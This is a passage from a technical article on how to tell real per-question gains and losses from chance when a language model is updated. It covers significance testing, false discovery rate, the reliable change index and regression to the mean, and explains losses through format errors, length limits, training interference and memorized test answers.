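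If the questions in case B had four options, the formula would give 24.7 chance losses. The correction subtracts this number from both counts and replaces negative results with zero, so the 20 observed losses would become zero and the 35 gains would become 10.3. The corrected counts would then differ by 10.3 instead of the net gain of 15.

The independence assumption probably makes the correction too small. The formula multiplies the old model's lucky answers by the new model's overall error rate, as if the new model were no more likely to fail those questions than any others. But a question that one model guesses on is often hard for the other as well. If the new model also guesses on every question where the old one guessed, it will get 75% of the old model's lucky answers wrong instead of 30%. In the example of 80% falling to 70%, the chance losses would be 5 points instead of 2.

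The assumption of uniform guessing can err in the other direction. A model that does not know the answer may choose the same tempting wrong option every time, so its solve rate is close to zero and the question is rarely gained or lost. The correction also leaves out questions that a model can work out on some attempts but not on others, such as the toss-ups behind all 25 losses in the earlier example. These questions can occur in any answer format.

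Harmon and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation, and ran each benchmark at least three times. They also checked the correction against a stricter count, in which a question is lost only if the old model solves it in two runs and the new model fails it in two. A toss-up meets that condition by chance one time in 16, compared with one in four for single runs, so 100 toss-ups would produce about six false losses instead of 25. The two measures were highly correlated across the benchmarks. That supports using the correction to see where losses are heaviest, but the correlation would be just as high if the correction were too small by a constant factor.

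## How can a real change on one question be told from luck?

The no-change baseline estimates how many questions would be gained or lost by luck, but not which ones. To repair the real losses in case B, a developer has to know which of the 20 lost questions they are. One attempt per model is not enough to identify them, so researchers repeat the attempts, test each question separately and guard against the errors that come from running hundreds of tests.

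### Testing one question

Suppose each model attempts the same question ten times. The old model never solves it and the new one solves it five times. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that both models have the same solve rate, so the five correct answers were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 attempts. Of the C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to place them, 252 give all five to the new model and another 252 give all five to the old one. The p-value is 504/15,504, or about 0.033.

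A rise from 6 correct answers out of 10 to 8 out of 10 gives p = 0.63, which is not evidence of either a change or stability. If the models had made 100 attempts each and solved the question 60 and 80 times, p would be about 0.003. Ten attempts per model are too few to detect a 20-point shift when success rates are not close to 0% or 100%. With three attempts each, even a change from 0 correct to 3 correct gives only p = 0.1.

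### Correcting for hundreds of tests

A 5% threshold allows up to 25 false alarms on a 500-question benchmark where nothing has changed. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 500 questions that gives 0.0001, and with ten attempts per model only a jump from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10 (or the reverse) would pass. With five attempts per model, no change could pass, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.008. MIT's course notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* (2015) give this as one reason the correction can be inappropriate.

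Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient standard, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a procedure flags. To keep it at 5% or below, an analyst does the following:

1. Sort the p-values of all m questions from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second lowest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
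4. Flag that question and every question before it in the list.

The limit therefore depends on how many other questions have changed. If the procedure flags 50 of 500 questions, each flagged question has a p-value of at most 0.005. For a question that the old model solved in 0 of 10 attempts, the table gives the p-value and the total number of questions the procedure would have to flag to include it.

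| New model's correct answers | p-value | Flagged questions needed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.087 | impossible |
| 5 of 10 | 0.033 | 326 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.011 | 109 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.0031 | 31 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.0007 | 8 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The rise from 0 to 5 looked convincing on its own, but it would count as a real change only if about two thirds of the benchmark's questions had changed. A rise from 0 to 7 would count in many ordinary comparisons.

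In an example from the University of Helsinki's *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, a 5% threshold with no correction produces 139 discoveries, 49 of them false. Bonferroni correction leaves 27, none of them false. Holding the false discovery rate at 5% is a compromise that leaves about 75, of which 3 are false.

The original guarantee was for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that it also holds for tests that are positively related in a certain way. Related questions are less of a problem here than for McNemar's test, because chance affects each attempt separately, even when two questions concern the same passage.

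Xu and colleagues checked the whole procedure on their frozen model, using 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. They had evaluated the untrained model eleven times, with 128 attempts per problem each time. They treated one evaluation as if it came from a new model, compared it with the other ten, and repeated this for each evaluation. Without a correction, 13 of the 660 tests falsely indicated an improvement, and holding the false discovery rate at 5% eliminated all 13.

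Pooling the eleven evaluations also made the test more sensitive. If the old model failed a problem in all 128 attempts of a single evaluation, the new model needs seven correct answers in 128 for the test to detect a rise. If the old model failed all 1,408 pooled attempts, the new model needs only two correct answers in 128.

The p-value limit rises with the number of real changes, so the test is slightly easier to pass on borderline questions when a model has changed a lot. The counts for two updates are therefore not strictly comparable unless the analyst also reports the highest p-value accepted for each. In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, these values were 0.0095 and 0.0094, so the problem did not arise.

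### A minimum shift and shuffled labels

A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. With 5,000 attempts per model, a rise in solve rate from 50% to 53% has a p-value of 0.003. Xu and Wu, who made 50 attempts per question in their GPT comparisons, therefore counted a change only if it was significant after the correction and the solve rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points.

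Xu and Wu also used the 20 points as an equivalence margin like Singh's. They called a question practically equivalent if the whole 95% range for its shift lay between −20 and +20 points, and inconclusive if it met neither standard.

The 20-point minimum is a convention, but it made little difference in their data. Lowering it to 10 would have raised the share of changed questions by at most two percentage points in any of their nine comparisons, because at 50 attempts the significance test already excludes most smaller shifts. Researchers can also set a minimum by comparing an unchanged model with itself. Xu and colleagues did this twenty times with their frozen model on the 1,163 near-toss-up problems, and no solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points. They counted 106 losses in one self-trained model, 58 of them larger than 23.4 points, and 88 in the other, 60 of them larger than 23.4 points.

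The last step checks the complete procedure by shuffling the model labels. For each question, the analyst pools both models' answers, splits them at random into two groups of K, labels one group "old" and the other "new", and reruns every step. Any change the procedure reports on the shuffled data is false. Xu and Wu did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and the procedure flagged no changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

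That is a good sign that the code works, but it is expected. When no question has changed, every flagged question is a false alarm, so a 5% false discovery rate means that the procedure flags any questions in at most 5% of shuffles. In the real data, where many questions have changed, the same guarantee still allows up to 5% of the flagged changes to be false on average.

### The reliable change index

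Clinical psychologists faced a similar problem earlier. A trial can show that a therapy helps on average without showing which patients it helped, and a patient's questionnaire score varies somewhat even if nothing about the patient has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, described an index that divides a patient's change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

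reliable change index = (score after − score before) / S_diff

S_diff = √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores across patients. Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, so a perfectly repeatable questionnaire has a reliability of 1 and an S_diff of zero. In their invented example, the standard deviation is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so S_diff is 4.74. A patient who moves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 15/4.74, or 3.16. Without a real change, the index would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 less than 5% of the time.

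Cacioli applied the index to language models by treating each question as a patient and its solve rate as the patient's score. The study used 2,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 in each of four subjects. Every model attempted every question ten times, for a total of 80,000 answers. To estimate the reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten attempts into two sets of five and correlated their solve rates, adjusting the result because each set had only half the attempts.

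The resulting S_diff was 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair. Multiplying these by 1.96 gives minimum shifts of 17 and 11 percentage points. Solve rates from ten attempts move in steps of 10 points, so a change had to be at least two answers out of ten to count as reliable in either pair.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
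| Improved, of all 2,000 questions | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Worsened, of all 2,000 questions | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Improved, of those left | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Worsened, of those left | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 50 points | 90 points |

The exclusions removed questions that both models always got right or always got wrong. These made up most of the benchmark, so most questions showed no change. Among the rest, gains and losses were both common and nearly balanced.

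The Llama figures are inconsistent. The percentages of all 2,000 questions imply that 426 changed, while the percentages of the remaining 952 imply that 591 did. The two totals should match, as they do for Qwen (560 each). Between 21% and 30% of the questions changed in the Llama pair, depending on which count is right.

Cacioli also compared the index with the usual practice of taking one greedy answer per model, using 1,997 questions from the Llama pair. The greedy answers changed verdict on 329 questions, and 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change. The 25% is a share of the questions where the verdict changed, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of unchanged questions. Among the questions without a reliable change, the greedy answers changed verdict on about 5%. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that changed reliably by the index. For example, both greedy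 answers can easily be correct even when the solve rate falls from 90% to 60%. Xu and Wu found a similar weakness in single random attempts, which missed 51% of their reliable changes and showed a change in the wrong direction for another 4%.

#### One error size for all questions

These error rates assume the index is correct, but it is unreliable for some questions. It uses one S_diff for the whole benchmark, although the random error in a solve rate depends on the solve rate itself. With ten attempts, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/10), which is zero for a question the model always solves and 0.158 for one it solves half the time. For Llama 3, the index uses an average error of 0.058.

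The threshold of two answers in ten is too low for questions with a solve rate near 50%. If an unchanged model attempts a question with a 50% solve rate ten times and then ten more, its two counts of correct answers differ by at least two in about half of all cases. This happens 11% of the time at a solve rate of 95%, and less than 1% of the time at 99%. Fisher's test avoids the problem by using each question's own counts.

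Cacioli acknowledges the mismatch but calls the single error size conservative, because a version with separate error sizes for easy and hard questions classed more changes as reliable. That claim is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic for toss-ups. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, note that the index assumes a normal distribution, but counts out of ten follow one only loosely. The index has also been criticized in its own field, where McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, writes that researchers have repeatedly shown it to be insufficient or invalid for various uses.

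Cacioli names a beta-binomial model as one alternative, which lets the solve rate vary instead of assuming one fixed value. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes such models in HiBayES, its software for analyzing evaluations. On results from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, the beta-binomial model fitted better than the plain binomial one.

#### The Qwen losses and the shuffled baseline

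Cacioli tested the Qwen pair's gains and losses against chance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled results was 299 for both gains and losses. The 306 observed gains exceeded that number, but the 254 observed losses did not, and Cacioli states that shuffling the labels could have produced them.

The test probably cannot show that the Qwen losses are all noise, although its result may sound that way. The description and the numbers both fit a shuffle that keeps a model's ten attempts at a question together and only swaps which set is "old" and which is "new". Such a swap turns a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain, so all 560 changes would remain in every shuffle. On average, about 280 would go in each direction, and the 95th percentile for either direction would be about 299. This shuffle tests whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the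 other. The smaller count can never exceed the 95th percentile, because it is at most half the total.

In the Llama pair, gains (321) and losses (270) both exceeded the baseline of 229. This should be impossible under the same shuffle. It appears to result from the two conflicting totals, because 426 changes would give a baseline of about 229, but the gains and losses add up to 591.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence. In at least half of Qwen's 560 reliable changes, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by nine or ten. If the chance of a correct answer stayed at 50%, a shift that large would happen about four times in 100,000. Many of the Qwen changes are therefore certainly real, and it would be strange if nearly all of those were gains. Shuffling the individual attempts, as Xu and Wu did, would show how many of the smaller changes are due to luck.

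### Regression to the mean

Even a careful test gives a false result if it uses the same attempts to choose questions and to measure the change on them. The old model in the earlier example always solves 250 questions, solves 100 half the time and never solves 150. In one run it fails about 200 questions, including about 50 that it solves half the time. If a developer collects these 200 as a "hard set" and runs the same model on them again, it will solve about 25. Its score will rise from 0% to about 12.5%, although the model hasn't changed. On the 300 questions that it solved, its score will fall from 100% to about 92%. This effect is called regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck helped to make them extreme.

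The two effects cancel on the full benchmark, so the net gain of an unchanged model is about zero, but they don't cancel when someone looks at only one side.

Luck can produce very large apparent changes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports a test of whether brief guidance from Anthropic's larger model Opus harms the answers of its small model Haiku. The test used problems that Haiku, Opus and a third model had all solved at first. With guidance, Haiku failed 69% to 83% of those from AIME and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. It failed a comparable share when it retried the same problems without guidance, which shows that its first successes had mostly been lucky.

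Cacioli's results show the same pattern. In the Llama pair, the old model solved 454 of the questions left after exclusions at most 20% of the time. Of these, 163 improved and none worsened. It solved another 187 at least 80% of the time, and of these, 105 worsened and none improved. Part of this is unavoidable, since a question at 0% cannot worsen. Another part is regression to the mean, because the same ten attempts were used both to sort the questions and to measure the change. Cacioli argues that regression cannot be the whole explanation, since it would not concentrate losses in physics for one pair and in law for the other.

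The remedy is to select questions with one set of attempts and measure the change with another. Xu and colleagues chose their 1,163 problems with eight attempts each, then discarded those attempts and measured the starting solve rates again with 128 new ones. Many solve rates were further from 50% than the first eight attempts had suggested. This left fewer problems near 50% than planned, but it could not create false gains or losses.

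Fresh attempts remove the luck in the original runs, but not the bias from how the questions were selected. The creators of MMLU-Pro used a group of models to filter questions from an older benchmark, MMLU. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reports new runs of five of those models on the questions that remained. Relative to their scores on all questions, they did 1.68 points worse than models of similar accuracy that had taken no part in the filtering. Since these scores came from new runs, the gap is not due to luck in the original ones, but probably arose because the filter kept questions on which these models are persistently weak. Similarly, a test made of the old model's failures favors any new model with different weaknesses, even one that is no better overall, and repeated attempts do not correct this.

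### Solved, unsolved and a buffer zone

Counting gained and lost questions requires a line between solved and unsolved, and a question near a single line can cross it by luck. Xu and colleagues' buffer between 41% and 59%, where a question keeps its earlier status, prevents most such crossings. They set its width from the number of attempts k:

thresholds = 1/2 ± 2 × √(1/(4k))

The square root is the typical error in the measured solve rate of a question the model solves half the time, and the buffer extends two of these errors on either side of 50%. With 128 attempts, it extends about 9 points each way. With ten attempts, it extends 32 points, so the thresholds would be 18% and 82%. With four attempts, it covers the whole range, so no question can change status.

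The buffer removed most of the false changes. On the 1,163 near-toss-ups, the frozen model showed 44 gains and 39 losses with a single cutoff at 50%, but only 4 gains and 5 losses with the buffer. The counts for a model trained on its own correct solutions fell much less, from 172 gains and 111 losses to 149 and 106, so most of what the buffer removed was noise.

The few remaining false changes come mainly from the first evaluation, when a question has no earlier status to keep. Xu and colleagues used a 50% threshold there, so a question that starts at 52% counts as solved and needs to fall by only a little over 11 points to count as lost. Excluding every question that starts inside the buffer eliminated the false changes, but it also removed 325 of the 1,163 questions and reduced the trained model's counts to 64 gains and 53 losses.

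A buffer also hides some real changes. A question whose solve rate falls from 95% to 62% still counts as "solved", although with 128 attempts per model the fall is far too large to be luck. That fall is a problem for a company that needs the right answer every time, and only the per-question test would reveal it.

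## How often do better models lose questions that the old one solved, and why?

Nearly every measured update loses some questions, even when the score clearly rises. When Xu and Wu compared three GPT models, on every benchmark where the score went up, the new model solved between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions much less often. Damage during training can cause such losses, but so can a reply in the wrong format, a limit on answer length, or an old answer that the model had only memorized.

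### From image classifiers to language models

Yan and colleagues introduced the usual measure of losses in their work on image classifiers. The negative flip rate is the number of lost questions divided by the number of all questions, L/N. Retention follows from it:

retention = 1 − negative flip rate / old accuracy

Chance in training can make a new classifier lose pictures that the old one labeled correctly, even though each classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both labeled 78.3% of the test pictures correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other loses 5.2% of the pictures, a retention of 93.4%, with no net gain in accuracy. Switching from AlexNet, an early network,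 to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still lost about 3% of the pictures.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the measure to language models. It compared an old and a new version of a model after both were trained in the same way on one task. The table shows the results for HellaSwag and GSM8K. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives losses as a share of the questions that the old model solved.

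| Update | Test | Accuracy | Lost, of all questions | Lost, of those solved before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72.2% to 71.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |
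| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |

Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that updates with smaller gains have more negative flips. This is partly true by definition, because the net gain is the questions gained minus the questions lost. On HellaSwag, the Llama 2 update gained 10.4% of the questions and the Phi 2 update gained 11.3%. The Llama 2 update shows almost no net gain only because it also lost three times as many questions as the Phi 2 update.

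The pattern also depends on whether losses are divided by all questions or only by those the old model solved. Phi 1.5 solved almost nine times as many GSM8K problems as Phi 1 and had the lowest negative flip rate on that test, yet it failed 59% of the few problems that Phi 1 had solved. When the old model solved few questions, the new model's negative flip rate will be low even if it fails most of them.

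### Three GPT models, nine comparisons

These studies gave each model one result per question, so they cannot separate real losses from luck. To do that, Xu and Wu had each model answer every question 50 times and applied the tests described in the previous section. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026, using the same prompts and "medium" reasoning setting throughout. The models gave 135,000 answers in total to 900 questions from three benchmarks: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following instructions in ways a program can check).

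In the table, "improved" and "worsened" questions changed reliably by at least 20 percentage points, and 20 points is also the margin for "equivalent".

| Update | Benchmark | Score change (points) | Improved | Worsened | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
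| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

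All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. Together they show 255 improvements and 202 declines, so 44% of the reliable changes were declines. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 improved on 34 prompts and got worse on 25, and its total score rose by only 1.9 points. Two scores fell from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but Sol still improved on some questions in both comparisons.

A worsened question in this table is not necessarily lost, because a model whose solve rate drops from 100% to 75% still usually gets it right. However, the inconclusive questions probably include some real declines that 50 attempts were too few to confirm.

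The number of lost questions depends heavily on which old model is the baseline. Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15 of the 100 olympiad problems but reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on only five. So at least ten of the 15 were not reliable losses for a customer who upgraded straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol, and many were presumably problems that GPT-5.5 had gained and Sol lost again.

The average change also differed by difficulty. The score rose from 64.0% with GPT-5.4 to 72.4% with Sol on the SuperGPQA questions that the benchmark labels easy, but only from 53.2% to 53.3% on those it labels hard.

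These loss rates may not be typical of other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose these three for having room to change. They first tried 11 candidates on 30 questions each and required that, on at least 35% of the questions, at least one model had a solve rate between 10% and 90%. MMLU-Pro failed with 7% and GPQA Diamond with 27%. Fewer results would probably change on a benchmark where the models nearly always succeed or fail. A company whose tasks are easy for both models can expect fewer losses than the table shows, while one whose tasks are near the limit of the models' ability may see as many or more.

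### Losses by stage of training

Xu and Wu could not see how OpenAI had trained its models. The training history of open models is usually public, so Harmon and colleagues could compare versions from before and after a particular training stage. They examined nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each stage as shares of all questions, corrected for guessing.

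| Stage | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning (learning to respond to requests) | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

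Specializing a model in code or mathematics was the only stage at which losses exceeded gains in every model, which is unsurprising because most of the benchmarks test something else. After light reasoning training, gains exceeded losses in all five models. Larger models tended to lose less. After the same kind of light training, losses were 7.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters, 5.3% in one with 14 billion and 3.9% in one with 32 billion.

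The last row ranges from almost no change to severe damage, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the variation. Broader training data seemed to help, as models trained on a mixture of subjects lost fewer questions than those trained only on code. At the low end, INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, apparently because training had barely altered it.

The correction for guessing does not remove differences between two runs of the same model, so all the figures in the table include some luck. INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of how much, because it was barely altered and still shows losses of 1.3%. It has 32 billion parameters, so most of the 6.7% that a model of the same size lost in instruction tuning is probably real. Smaller models may vary more from run to run, so luck could explain more of their losses.

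Gains and losses often fell in different subjects. A version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gained 35.0% of the mathematics questions and lost 3.3%. In the culture category, it gained 2.8% and lost 29.0%. Harmon and colleagues repeatedly single out culture as vulnerable, but their category has only two tasks, judging whether statements about sports are plausible and recommending films, so it would be risky to conclude that reasoning training erases cultural knowledge in general.

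### Right answers in the wrong format

A researcher can check whether a lost question reflects a lost ability by asking it again with a grader that accepts another format, or with a higher limit on answer length. If the model now solves the question, it still has the ability.

Format accounts for some of the largest losses in the study by Harmon and colleagues. Two models that NVIDIA trained on programming problems lost 17.7% and 14.9% of the questions. The researchers read individual responses and found that these models often put the answer inside Python code, where the grader could not find it. Models trained on code also tended to reply with a number when the options were numbers and the grader expected a letter.

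The prompt can have the same effect. Harmon and colleagues tested Qwen models that had received extra training on code, first with a plain chat prompt and then with a few worked examples that showed the expected format. The losses looked large with the chat prompt but were much smaller with the examples, although the models were the same.

The clearest measurement comes from IFBench, whose official grader has two settings. Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring checks it again after removing certain superficial differences in formatting. Xu and Wu report both:

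| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Difference between loose and strict | 6.3 points | 5.1 points | 9.0 points |

Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points below it under loose scoring, because almost all of the drop came from formatting. Out of 15,000 replies from each model, the number that failed only because of formatting rose from 771 for GPT-5.5 to 1,352 for Sol, while the number that failed for other reasons rose from 4,528 to 4,534.

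Some of the lost prompts may still be lost under loose scoring. Xu and Wu report only the total for that setting, and a nearly unchanged total can result from gains and losses that cancel. We therefore can't tell how many of the 13.3% of prompts that worsened would also have worsened under loose scoring.

Whether the format failures count as a loss of ability depends on the use, since they matter more when software reads the output than when a person does. IFBench tests how exactly a model follows instructions, so correct formatting is arguably part of what it should measure. In a test of chemistry or law, the same failure would not be evidence of how well the model knows the subject.

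On olympiad problems, Sol gave 203 fewer correct answers out of 5,000 than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 229 more wrong ones. Format failures don't explain the drop, because they fell from 26 to zero. Shorter thinking doesn't explain it either, since Sol's replies averaged 3,766 tokens and GPT-5.5's averaged 3,705. Xu and Wu do not identify the cause.

### Answers that run out of room

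Most evaluations limit the number of tokens in an answer, and an answer that reaches the limit before stating a result counts as wrong. Training that makes a model more thorough can therefore lower its score.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the version that learned from a larger model's solutions also picked up that model's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. By a simple count, this version lost the most questions, although it also improved the most. Its accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose by 13 to 16 points in three training runs, even though 36% to 46% of its answers still hit a higher limit of 8,192 tokens. Xu and colleagues excluded its losses from their analysis because they could not tell which questions it had become unable to solve and which it had not finished answering.

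A truncated answer can also be a sign that training has damaged the model. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with its own majority vote as the reward, began to repeat itself endlessly in all three training runs. By the end of the runs, between 76% and 100% of its answers hit the length limit. A higher limit would only have produced more repetition. A researcher has to read some of the unfinished answers to tell this kind of damage from a limit that is too low.

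A length limit doesn't cause losses if it is high enough or if there is none. Xu and Wu set no limit, and none of their 135,000 answers was cut off, so length limits explain none of the losses in their table.

### Interference during training

A model stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training on one problem changes those weights, which can make the model worse at another.

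Qin and colleagues describe how this can happen in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each training problem several times, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Each attempt's "advantage" is how much better it did than the average attempt at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt at a problem is correct, each is average and has an advantage of zero, so the problem has no direct influence on the update. Other problems still change the weights, and nothing in the reward prevents those changes from making the model lose its solution to the mastered problem.

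Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, put this interference into a formula. Suppose the model trains on one solution, and we want to know what happens to the probability of another solution, which belongs to a different problem. The update moves the weights in the direction that makes the trained solution more likely, by an amount proportional to the learning rate and the advantage. For a small step,

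change in log-probability of the other solution ≈ learning rate × advantage × K

K is the product of the two solutions' gradients and measures whether the same weight changes make both more likely. If K is positive, the two solutions become more or less likely together, so learning a correct solution to one problem helps the model solve the other, but unlearning an incorrect one makes it worse at the other. If K is negative, these effects are reversed. A correct solution can therefore become less likely even though the model never trained on that problem.

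To see which effect was stronger in practice, Nguyen and colleagues collected correct solutions from models before training, then tracked the probability the models assigned to those solutions while training on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On average, this probability fell faster and faster as training went on. Across pairs of checkpoints, a larger fall went with a larger drop in the number of test problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. This correlation supports interference as the cause but doesn't prove it.

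Their final results show that average accuracy can hide losses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the average solve rate rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. That share fell in ten of their 12 combinations of model and test. An ordinary comparison would miss most of these losses, because a question that the old model solves once in 100 attempts will usually appear as "both wrong".

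#### Correct-set turnover

Qin and colleagues use the term "correct-set turnover" for the way a model keeps gaining some questions and losing others during training. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and repeatedly tested it on a separate set of 700 questions. Accuracy rose for about 100 training steps and then leveled off, but the number of questions that the model had solved in an earlier test and now failed kept climbing. By step 450, it had solved about 500 questions at least once and was failing about 190 of those.

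Some of that climb would occur even if training had stopped. The old model from the running example always solves 250 questions and solves another 100 half the time. If this unchanged model is tested repeatedly, it solves about 300 questions each time, but the number it has solved at least once grows from 300 to 325 after the second test, to about 338 after the third, and eventually to 350. The number "once solved but now failed" therefore rises from zero to 25, then 38, then toward 50, while accuracy stays flat. Qin and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their curve alone cannot show how many losses training caused.

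The same caution applies to the paper's checks on training problems that the model had once solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), the model failed at least once. With eight attempts per check, the paper's usual number, a model with a constant solve rate of 97% would fail at least once in about 22% of checks. The model's solve rate on many of the "regressed" problems may therefore have been slightly below 100% all along.

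A controlled experiment gives better evidence of drift. Qin and colleagues took two copies of a model from the same checkpoint and trained one on a group of mastered problems immediately, and the other after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the second copy fell behind on those problems. Luck in the measurement affects both copies equally, so it cannot explain the gap. But some of the gap may reflect what the first copy gained from the training rather than what the second forgot.

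The strongest evidence that training can make a model lose solutions comes from Xu and colleagues. Their self-trained model's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but in the same run it lost 106 of the 1,163 near-toss-up questions. An unchanged model typically loses eight.

Random choices during training affect the balance of losses and gains, as they did for the image classifiers. Xu and colleagues repeated the majority-vote version of their training three times with different random seeds and compared the results on 175 problems. The model lost 0.55 questions for every one it gained in the first run, 1.53 in the second and 1.33 in the third. Its accuracy rose by 4.0 points in the first run, then fell by 2.8 in the second and 1.0 in the third. A developer who trained this model only once could have concluded either that the method improved accuracy or that it reduced it.

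### Memorized answers and faulty grading

If the old model's training data contained the test, the model solved some questions by recalling the answers rather than working them out. Later training can overwrite the memorized answers, and the new model then loses those questions even if it has become better at the subject.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between zero and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models' scores rose sharply with about 100 copies or more. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved practically none of them.

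The researchers then gave the models ordinary training on a separate set of MATH problems. This made the correct test solutions more probable in models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, and less probable in models that had seen more than ten. But on problems with changed numbers, the correct solutions became more probable in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were thus learning some mathematics while forgetting the answers they had memorized.

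Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability of the reference solutions in this experiment, not the number of lost questions. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism, but not how often it explains losses in practice. A researcher who suspects this mechanism can change the numbers in the lost questions and give them to the old model. If the old model fails the changed versions, the update probably removed a memorized answer.

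An error in the answer key can also turn an improvement into a loss. If the old model gave the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because the mistake is common on the web, a new model that works out the right answer will lose the question. Ten such errors in the 500-question benchmark could account for half of the 20 losses in case B.

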